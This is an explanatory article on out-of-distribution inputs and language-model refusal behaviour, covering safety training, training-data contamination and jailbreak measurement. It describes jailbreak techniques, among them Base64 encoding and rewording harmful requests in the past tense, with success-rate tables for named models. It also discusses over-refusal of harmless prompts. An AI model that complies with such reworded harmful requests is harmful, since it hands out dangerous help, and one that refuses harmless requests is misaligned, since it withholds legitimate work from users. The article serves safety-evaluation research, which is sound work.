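# What out-of-distribution means for a language model's safety behaviour

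## Training data, novelty and refusal: the basic ideas

In machine learning, an input is *out of distribution* (OOD) when it is unlike the data a model learned from. The term often comes up in discussions of the safety of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. But a model that refuses a harmful request in plain English may answer it when someone rewrites it in an unusual form. The usual explanation is that the unusual form was out of distribution, so the model had never learned to refuse anything like it.

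That diagnosis claims both that the prompt differs from the training data and that training gave the model nothing it could use on that prompt. People often observe the first and infer the second. This inference can be wrong, because a model may easily handle a prompt that looks strange and fail on one that looks ordinary.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. *Post-training* turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. *Safety training* is the part of post-training that teaches the model which requests to refuse and how to refuse them.

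The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data anyone can download. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and two shorter stages added 150 to 200 billion more. Post-training then had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization, it learned from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it received rewards, mostly for answers a program could check.

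Safety examples make up a small part of this training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, of which 10,957 come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when not to comply. For the preference step, *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) counts 26,706 safety pairs. A prompt and its two answers average about 1,040 tokens, so these pairs total about 28 million tokens, or one token for every 210,000 in pretraining. The fine-tuning data also contains other safety examples, but they don't raise the overall share much.

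What does training on such examples do to the model? Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the usual objective as

$$\pi_* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in X,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this step, $x$ a prompt from the training set $X$, $y$ a response and $r$ a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, explain, developers first fit the reward function to people's judgements of the model's outputs. The last term penalizes drift away from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

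$$\pi_*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right).$$

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and starts out refusing a certain prompt 10% of the time. If refusing earns $2\beta$ more reward than complying, training multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the refusal rate rises to about 45%. The objective guarantees this only for prompts in $X$. For any other prompt, the refusal rate depends on how the network generalizes.

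A model can also generalize too far and refuse harmless requests. This is called *over-refusal*, and lopsided training data can encourage it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, added short harmless requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain". Without them, almost all the short task requests in the safety data would have been paired with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse requests because of their format. Researchers test for over-refusal with sets such as XSTest, which contains what *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) calls "near-miss benign prompts". A question about how to kill a frozen computer program is of this type.

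### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks that use the same technique, such as role play, form an *attack family*. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) started from a prompt P that the model should refuse and let an attacker submit a modified prompt P′. They sorted the outcomes by hand into refusals, on-topic answers to P, and unclear results, for example where the model had not understood P′.

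Most later studies leave the sorting to a *judge*, usually another language model. The judge reads a request and a response and outputs 1 if the response complies and 0 if it does not. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which the judge outputs 1 within a stated number of attempts.

The number of attempts can greatly affect a measured success rate. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this to a published comparison that sampled 392 responses per request for one method and only one for the other. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds 98% of the time. They also sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 160 unmodified requests, at a high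 randomness setting, and reached a success rate of 83% without a jailbreak.

Judges also make mistakes. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, only because the judge errs in different directions on the two. They also found "harmful" test prompts that no reasonable reading of the provider's policy would forbid, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps, so a model that answers them has not failed.

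### Out of which distribution?

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, formally define out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ the correct output. The test data are in distribution if $P^{tr}(X,Y) = P^{te}(X,Y)$, where $tr$ stands for training and $te$ for test. Otherwise there is a *distribution shift*, and the test data are OOD. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the rule $P(Y|X)$ stays the same, as when a classifier that learned to recognise dogs from pictures taken on grass is given a picture of a dog in a raincoat. Under *semantic shift*, the rule changes or a new class appears, as when a classifier for cats and dogs is given a picture of a fox. A harmful request in new wording is a covariate shift, because the correct response is still a refusal. A new company policy on what to refuse is a semantic shift.

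Applying the definition requires specifying which data count as the training distribution. The choice is obvious for a small image classifier, but a language model's training distribution could be the pretraining text, all the post-training data or the safety examples alone. The same prompt can be in distribution for one of these and OOD for another.

Image researchers ran into the problem early. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that a standard robustness test of blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures was OOD for models that had seen only ImageNet's curated photographs. Web-scale collections already contain blur and compression artefacts, so a high score may now reflect exposure to the distortions. In language research the label covers very different things. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), it can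 mean a passage of 128 words where earlier ones had 10 to 64. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier as an example of an OOD prompt, although it closely resembles a very old riddle.

*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) defines five roughly nested regions that make the reference data explicit. The invented, harmless examples below assume a chatbot whose safety training consists of declining questions about Harry Potter, a task borrowed from the *Internal Causal Mechanisms* experiments.

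| Region | What it contains | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| R4 | All text, with or without meaning | A question about Harry Potter followed by random characters |
| R3 | Text with meaning | A contrived script in which a lighthouse keeper must discuss wizards in seven-word sentences |
| R2 | The pretraining distribution | "My niece loves those Hogwarts books, who wrote them?" |
| R1 | Text close to the safety examples | "Who is the author of the Harry Potter books?" |
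| R0 | The safety examples | "Who wrote the Harry Potter books?" |

Addepalli and colleagues note that R0 may not lie wholly inside R2, because developers can write safety examples that are unlike anything on the web.

The inputs of most interest are inside R2 but outside R1. They are ordinary by the standards of pretraining, so the model understands them, but safety training may never have covered them. Wei and colleagues named the resulting failure *mismatched generalization*, meaning that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. Their leading example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. On 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer 34% of the time when both the request and the reply were to be in Base64, and 9% of the time when only the request was. With both in Base64, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an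 on-topic answer only 3% of the time, and 91% of its responses were unclear because it could not read the code. GPT-4's greater ability therefore made it more vulnerable to this attack. These models are from 2023, but the idea is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates it and tests it on newer attacks.

Wei and colleagues proposed a second mechanism, *competing objectives*, which doesn't require the prompt to be novel. Training teaches a model to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly, and a prompt can make these behaviours conflict with refusal. A jailbreak that looks odd may therefore succeed for a reason unrelated to how odd it is.

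### Three kinds of novelty

"Unlike the training data" also needs a measure of likeness. Three are in play, and they often disagree.

*Surface novelty* is how little a prompt's wording overlaps with the training text. Let $G_n(x)$ be the set of all runs of $n$ consecutive words (*n-grams*) in a prompt $x$, and $G_n(D)$ the same for the training data $D$. The overlap is

$$\text{overlap}_n(x) = \frac{|G_n(x) \cap G_n(D)|}{|G_n(x)|},$$

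and surface novelty is one minus that.

*Embedding novelty* is how far a prompt lies from the training examples in a space of meanings. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each text into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, in such a way that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Addepalli and colleagues use the cosine distance

$$d(x',x) = 1 - \cos(\text{Enc}(x), \text{Enc}(x')), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

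Cosine distance is 0 when two embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The distance from a prompt to its nearest training example measures how novel the prompt is.

Suppose the Harry Potter chatbot again has "Who wrote the Harry Potter books?" as its only training example. The new question "Name the author behind Hogwarts" shares none of its four word pairs with the example, so it has the highest possible surface novelty. "Who wrote the Harry Truman books?" shares three of its five. Now suppose, with made-up numbers, that an encoder maps the training example to (0.8, 0.6), the Hogwarts question to (0.6, 0.8) and the Truman question to (0, 1). The Hogwarts question is then at distance 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 from the example and the Truman question at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the Hogwarts question is closer in meaning even though the Truman question is closer in wording. A chatbot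 that went by wording would answer the Truman question, which it should decline, and decline the Hogwarts question, which it should answer.

*Perplexity* is a third score that researchers use for strangeness. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity depends on the model making the predictions. With an ordinary pretrained model, it measures distance from pretraining text, so it flags the random characters in R4 but not a fluent question that safety training missed.

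A prompt is *functionally novel* if training taught the model nothing that lets it handle the prompt correctly. The Hogwarts question is novel on the surface, but it is not functionally novel if learning to decline the training example is enough for the model to decline this question too. Researchers cannot determine functional novelty from the prompt alone. They can test for it directly by training one copy of a model with certain examples and one without, then comparing how the two behave on the prompt.

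If we call a prompt OOD whenever the model gets it wrong, we can't use OOD to explain the model's failures, because "it failed because it was OOD" would mean only that it failed. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) comes close to this usage. It calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and proposes a definition based on how the model performs. Such a definition is sensible for an engineer who must decide when to trust a landing system.

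### When does novelty predict failure?

If novelty explains failure, a novelty score should rank the prompts a model mishandles above those it handles correctly. The *AUC*, or area under the curve, measures how well the score does this. The curve plots the share of failures flagged against the share of successes wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two failures have novelty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

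A monitor in daily use needs a specific threshold, so many studies also report *recall at a fixed false positive rate*. This is the share of failures the monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag at most, say, 5% of the successes. In the example above, a threshold of 0.8 raises no false alarms and catches one of the two failures, which is a recall of 50% at a false positive rate of zero. When failures are rare, even a monitor with good figures can produce mostly false alarms. Among a million prompts with 1,000 failures, 80% recall at a 5% false positive rate means 800 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones.

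In much of the literature, the detector's task is to separate data from two different sources, regardless of whether the model got anything wrong. A distance score can fail even at this task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When they showed it dogs, a standard distance score in its feature space separated them from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

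Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, drew the distinction most sharply. They call the set of inputs that a model gets right its *scope*, and argue that a safety monitor should look for inputs outside the scope, whether or not they are OOD. Crossing the two properties gives a grid of four cells, here with the Harry Potter chatbot:

| | Handled correctly | Mishandled |
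|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Declines a question from its safety examples | Answers a question from its safety examples |
| **Novel** | Declines a question in wording it never met | Answers a question in wording it never met |

Refusing the question about Harry Truman would count as mishandling as well.

The OOD explanation works only if failures are concentrated in the bottom right cell. In image recognition, both off-diagonal cells also contain many cases. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. A brightness change lowered the same type of network's accuracy on test images from 94% to 80%, so it still classified most of them correctly, though there is no natural line for deciding whether those brightened images are OOD. The team also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which always correctly identified the dataset an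 image came from, and tested it on 27 collections of OOD images and two network designs. Even when the OOD images belonged to entirely new classes, which the network cannot classify correctly, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse with altered and adversarial images.

Language models also fail on inputs similar to their training data, and safety data can even contribute to these failures. Bhalla and colleagues found that training on Dolci, the Olmo 3 preference dataset that includes 26,706 safety pairs, left models less robust to jailbreaks than they had been after supervised fine-tuning.

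The examples in the bottom right cell are also likely to be a biased sample. Attackers keep the prompts that work and discard the rest, so a collection of known jailbreaks consists of odd prompts that succeeded. It is poor evidence of how often odd prompts succeed in general. A fair test needs novel prompts that nobody selected for success, and familiar ones for comparison.

### Closed training data

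Filling in the grid requires knowing what a model was trained on, which the companies behind the best-known models do not publish. Wei and colleagues thought that safety training probably contained nothing like Base64, but for GPT-4 and Claude they were "limited to indirect confirmation". Their results would also fit a model whose safety training included encoded requests but taught it too little.

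Researchers have found partial ways around this. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that process images and text, measures how rarely its material overlaps with open models' training data and infers that overlap is also rare for closed models. This inference is reasonable but limited, because a closed model's data may differ from anything public. Other researchers control the training themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small model trained only on machine-written children's stories without spelling mistakes, so any typo is new to it. Others limit their claim to a dataset they can inspect. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a judge model classified 98% of the jailbreak test conversations as fitting the description of a jailbreak, compared with 2.9% of the monitor's training conversations.

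The reference data also change over time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that users adapt their prompts to a model's outputs, and that automated evaluations of those outputs shape future training data. A jailbreak that is new to every model one year may be in the safety training data the next, so a claim that a prompt is OOD should include a date as well as the name of a dataset.

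Checking whether a prompt is novel is much easier with a fully open model such as Olmo 3, because anyone can search its training text. But the search still needs a measure of similarity, and a search for matching words will miss examples that teach the same thing in different words.

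## Reworded duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded versions of questions from benchmarks, the standard tests of skills such as programming and reasoning. They searched by meaning instead of by wording.

They call a training item a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if the two are worded differently but learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. Training on such items is *soft contamination*. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that checks whether two lists have any element in common. One of Olmo 3's post-training tasks is to build a list of the elements that two lists share. Anyone who can build that list only has to check whether it is empty, so the training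 task covers the test task. Yet the two problem statements have no two consecutive words in common, so the MBPP task has the highest possible surface novelty relative to this training item for any n-gram longer than one word.

### A two-stage search

The team embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They measured the cosine similarity between each text and each item in four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, are about code, and CodeForces consists of competitive programming problems. The other two are MuSR, from which the team used murder mysteries with two suspects, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles.

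For MBPP and CodeForces, the team then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether the closest matches were duplicates. They took either the top 100 or a random 100 from the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets. A pair counted as duplicates if the training task was the same as the test task, covered it, or contained the insight needed to solve it. A stronger Gemini model checked the pairs that Flash accepted.

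The search found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP task. Few of these were simple paraphrases. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two statements described different problems that the same algorithm solves. In another 22.6% of the MBPP pairs, the training task was more general, like the one about lists. One duplicate was a comment in Chinese above a line of code that sorts a dictionary.

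Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to validate the judge. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that people had labelled as the same task. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training task covered the test task, and it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any type of non-duplicate. The team concludes that its prevalence figures are lower bounds.

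That doesn't quite follow, because an item counts as contaminated if the judge accepts just one of its many candidates. The judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs. If its errors were independent, 100 unrelated candidates would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one false duplicate ($1 - 0.955^{100} \approx 0.99$). The second check should remove many of these errors. More importantly, about 40% of the sampled MBPP matches were duplicates, roughly nine times the false acceptance rate. For CodeForces, the judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs. So duplicates are clearly common, but the figure of exactly 100% for MBPP is less certain.

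The share of duplicates rose steeply with cosine similarity. It was below 1% for similarities under about 0.35, climbed between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60–85% above 0.8. Similarity is a good way to find candidates, but even among pairs above 0.8, 15–40% were different tasks. The nearest training text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, although most of the others had a duplicate further down the similarity ranking. A novelty score based on the distance to the nearest training example would have missed those duplicates.

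### What standard decontamination misses

Developers try to remove test items from their training data, a step known as *decontamination*. Most methods look for shared n-grams. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a recent family of open models, looked for runs of eight tokens that a training document shares with a benchmark question, extended each match token by token, and gave rare runs more weight. It acknowledges that this method will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

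Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published methods and applied them to the duplicates they had confirmed:

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared strings of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared runs of 13 words or tokens | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
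| All the methods they tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures may be somewhat too pessimistic, because the Olmo team had already removed some of the easiest matches from part of this data. Ettinger and colleagues focused this cleaning on the middle stage of training, since earlier research suggested that models memorize most near the end of pretraining. In the reinforcement learning data, however, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test puzzles, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.

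Developers can search for duplicates by meaning, but it is hard to decide how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an earlier post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, reports trying embeddings and returning to n-grams because embeddings could not reliably separate paraphrases from texts on the same topic. Some newer methods combine the two. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA checked its post-training data for both word overlap and embedding similarity. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, which were only about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that tolerates substituted, inserted and deleted words. It flagged 36 benchmark items that an exact search had not flagged.

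New wording, then, does not show that a task is new, though safety researchers sometimes assume it does. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, reports that its training data shared no run of ten or more words with two safety benchmarks, and takes this as a sign that its results reflect generalization rather than memorization. The check rules out long copied passages, but its result would have been the same if the training data had contained a reworded version of every test task.

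### Does a model learn from duplicates?

Finding a duplicate in the training data doesn't show that the model learned from it. One published example pairs an MBPP task about the volume of a sphere with a C function that gets the volume wrong, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the *seen* items, and tested it on the original items from both halves. They made the MuSR duplicates by generating new stories from the same underlying facts. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote new solutions. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, reordered the clues or swapped categories, such as shapes for colours. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning that Olmo 3 learned to imitate.

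The team also fine-tuned the model on texts that were close to the test items in embedding space but were not duplicates. They then tested each model on a related control benchmark: detective stories for MuSR, science questions for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (another set of Python exercises) for MBPP. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
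| **MuSR:** none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New stories, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| Close non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic:** none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Close non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP:** none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
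| Reworded tasks, new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Close non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, fine-tuning on new stories raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. The unseen mysteries had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, so the model must have learned something about this type of mystery and not just the answers to particular ones. Part of what it learned probably came from Claude's reasoning, because the gain was only about 16 points when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the reasoning.

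Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains *shallow generalization* when they extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains don't extend further is weak. The model scored near chance on the detective stories, where random guessing gives about 24%, and science questions have little to do with logic grids. Accuracy on HumanEval, the only control that closely resembles its target, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on reworded MBPP tasks seems to have improved the model's Python more generally.

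ZebraLogic is an exception in the other direction. Paraphrased puzzles barely helped, even on the seen half, and combining paraphrasing, reordering and swapping categories lowered accuracy to about 28%. The paper suggests that these changes took the puzzles and the reasoning too far from the form of the test. The result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the original puzzles. Still, it shows that a model can train on reworded problems without getting better at the originals.

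Training on close non-duplicates produced no clear gain on any benchmark, so closeness in embedding space does not show that training taught the task. The best evidence is from ZebraLogic, where most of the close matches were much easier logic puzzles and training on close matches lowered the model's score by 14 points. The other two comparisons are less informative. The texts closest to the MuSR mysteries had a similarity of only about 0.4, so they were not very close. On MBPP, training on reworded tasks beat training on close non-duplicates by 4.8 points on the unseen half, about one standard error.

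### Training at a realistic rate

Those experiments used only duplicates, but real training data contains few of them. The team drew its sample of MBPP matches from 0.1% of the texts, and 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates. It multiplied these figures to estimate a natural rate of about 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples.

They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each. They trained the clean model only on ordinary examples from Olmo 3's data. For the other two, they replaced 500 of those examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries, using reworded duplicates for one model and exact copies for the other. The table shows accuracy on the seen and unseen halves of the mysteries after ten passes through the data.

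| Model | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5 / 51.0 | 69.4 / 62.4 | 75.5 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4 / 59.0 | 73.6 / 68.9 | 99.2 / 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3 / 63.3 | 77.6 / 74.7 | 100.0 / 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points over the clean run in all three models. For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because the clean run's accuracy fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. After five passes, Olmo 3's two runs were indistinguishable on unseen items, while the Qwen3.5 run with duplicates was already 12.6 points ahead of its clean run.

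The "natural" rate is also only partly natural. It comes from easy programming exercises, which are common on the web, whereas the team found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. They also duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so mysteries made up 5% of the fine-tuning data.

### Recalling a text and solving a task

After training on exact copies, Qwen3 8B solved 99.2% of the seen mysteries but only 65.6% of the unseen ones, a gap of 33.6 points, compared with 4.7 points after training on semantic duplicates. The larger gap suggests that the model memorized particular answers from the exact copies. It also learned something more general from them, since its accuracy on the unseen mysteries was 6.6 points higher than in the clean run and statistically indistinguishable from its accuracy after training on semantic duplicates. The same was true of Qwen3.5 9B, but Olmo 3 gained essentially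 nothing on unseen mysteries from exact copies.

Researchers usually test for recall by giving a model the start of a training text and checking whether it reproduces the rest. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, count a text as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, generates the next 32 exactly. They note that a model can pass this test on a text it never saw, for instance by continuing a numbered sequence. Conversely, *FictionalQA* (2025), a study of how models pick up facts from documents, found that models very often learn a fact without being able to reproduce any document that contains it.

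Even recall doesn't require exact repetition. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten variants of a sequence in a model's training data and measured how well a test could detect the model's memory of the original. With identical copies, the AUC was 0.90. Replacing four tokens in the copies lowered it only to 0.87, and replacing about a third lowered it to 0.68. A single exact copy gave 0.59, so the original was easier to detect after ten heavily altered copies than after one exact copy.

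*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore proposes to count a text as training data if the training set contained a near-duplicate of it. This covers small changes in wording, but not two different problem statements with the same solution. Exact wording still matters to some extent. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers took many pairs of paraphrased sentences and inserted one sentence from each pair into the training data. After as few as four repetitions, models began to assign a higher probability to the inserted sentence than to its paraphrase.

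If a company's closed model shows no sign of having memorized a prompt, then, that is poor evidence that the prompt is new to it. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and found that tests based on a model's output probabilities can do no better than guessing whether a text was in the pretraining data. Even a test that recognised every memorized string would not show whether the model had learned to handle the same request in other words.

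### Duplicates in safety data

Spiesberger and colleagues studied reasoning and programming, not refusal, so applying their results to harmful requests is an inference and calls for caution. A judge can check whether one algorithm solves two programming problems, but no such check can show whether learning to refuse one wording of a harmful request is enough to make a model refuse another.

No one seems to have published a comparable search of open safety-training data for semantic duplicates of safety benchmarks. *Tulu 3* comes closest, but it used word matching. It counted a test prompt as overlapping if more than half of its tokens were in eight-token runs it shared with a single training prompt. By this measure, the safety dataset WildGuardMix overlapped with 39.7% of the prompts in Do-Anything-Now, a collection of jailbreaks posted online. Another safety dataset, WildJailbreak, overlapped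 with 6.3% of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A small part of a training set can cover a large part of a test. To remove the overlap with its safety tests, the team had to delete only 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 0.7% of WildJailbreak.

Overlap also varies greatly between benchmarks. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compared a body of safety text with three sets of harmful requests and found overlap for 2 of 520 prompts in AdvBench, 3 of 200 in the unsafe part of XSTest, and 196 of 1,000 in BeaverTails. Of the 196, 185 were exact matches, and BeaverTails was itself one of the sources of the safety text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a *guard model*, a separate classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. A check after training found that 27.1% of a Russian test set overlapped with the model's training data. The check could not detect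 translated prompts, so the true overlap may be higher.

Safety benchmarks also contain items that nearly duplicate each other. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found considerably more of this repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench than in a mathematics benchmark of the same size, and the repeated items often share the same harmful intent and nearly the same context. One training example may therefore prepare a model for several test items.

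A few safety studies compare embeddings. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that 5.1% of its prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some prompt in WildGuardMix, and treats those as near-duplicates. The Olmo 3 results suggest that such a threshold can count different tasks as duplicates and miss real ones, although the right threshold depends on the encoder and the type of text.

*StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model for AI agents, reports that the tools in the model's training examples often resembled those in its tests. It notes that similarity alone could not show whether this had helped, so it also reports results after retraining the model without the examples whose tools had a similarity above 0.9 to a test tool. Performance did not systematically fall, which suggests that the model's results did not depend on having seen those particular tools.

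## Harmful requests put in the past tense

A seemingly trivial change of wording can stop a model from refusing a harmful request. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rephrased harmful requests as questions about the past and found that many leading models of the time then answered them. For example, the harmless request "Write a guide to baking bread" might become "How did people bake bread in the 2010s?"

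Questions about how people did harmful things in the past are common in ordinary text, so they lie well inside the pretraining distribution. They could be novel only relative to the safety examples.

### The 2024 experiment

The study used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, covering ten categories such as fraud, malware and harassment. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each request as a question in the past tense. The researchers tried each request 20 times, with a new rewording and a new answer each time, and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer was unsafe.

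Three judges assessed the answers. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it broke safety guidelines and completed the task. Llama 3 70B labelled an answer unsafe only if it gave specific harmful details. The third judge was a simple rule that checked for stock refusal phrases. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama judge) | Past tense (keyword rule) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
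|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 32 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 61 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 73 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 68 | 59 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 70 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 80 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 73 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 79 | 94 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 50 | 77 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 82 | 56 |

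For GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% to 88%. It was already 57% on a single attempt, so repetition explains only part of the rise.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried an older attack that adds an optimized string of odd characters to the request. Measured with the Llama judge, it succeeded on GPT-4o only 1% of the time, compared with 65% for the past tense. The strings look far stranger than a question about the past, so a perplexity score would have ranked the less successful attack as further out of distribution. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the strings were optimized against a different model and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to resist them. If it did, that would confirm that a model can learn to handle prompts that look very odd.

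### What counts as a success

The Llama judge's figures for past-tense requests are 17 to 42 points below the GPT-4 judge's. The choice of judge also changes the ranking of models. R2D2, a model trained to resist the odd-character attack, looks worse than GPT-4o when GPT-4 is the judge and better when Llama is. The keyword rule also has problems, counting 34% of the direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successes when each of the other judges counted 1%.

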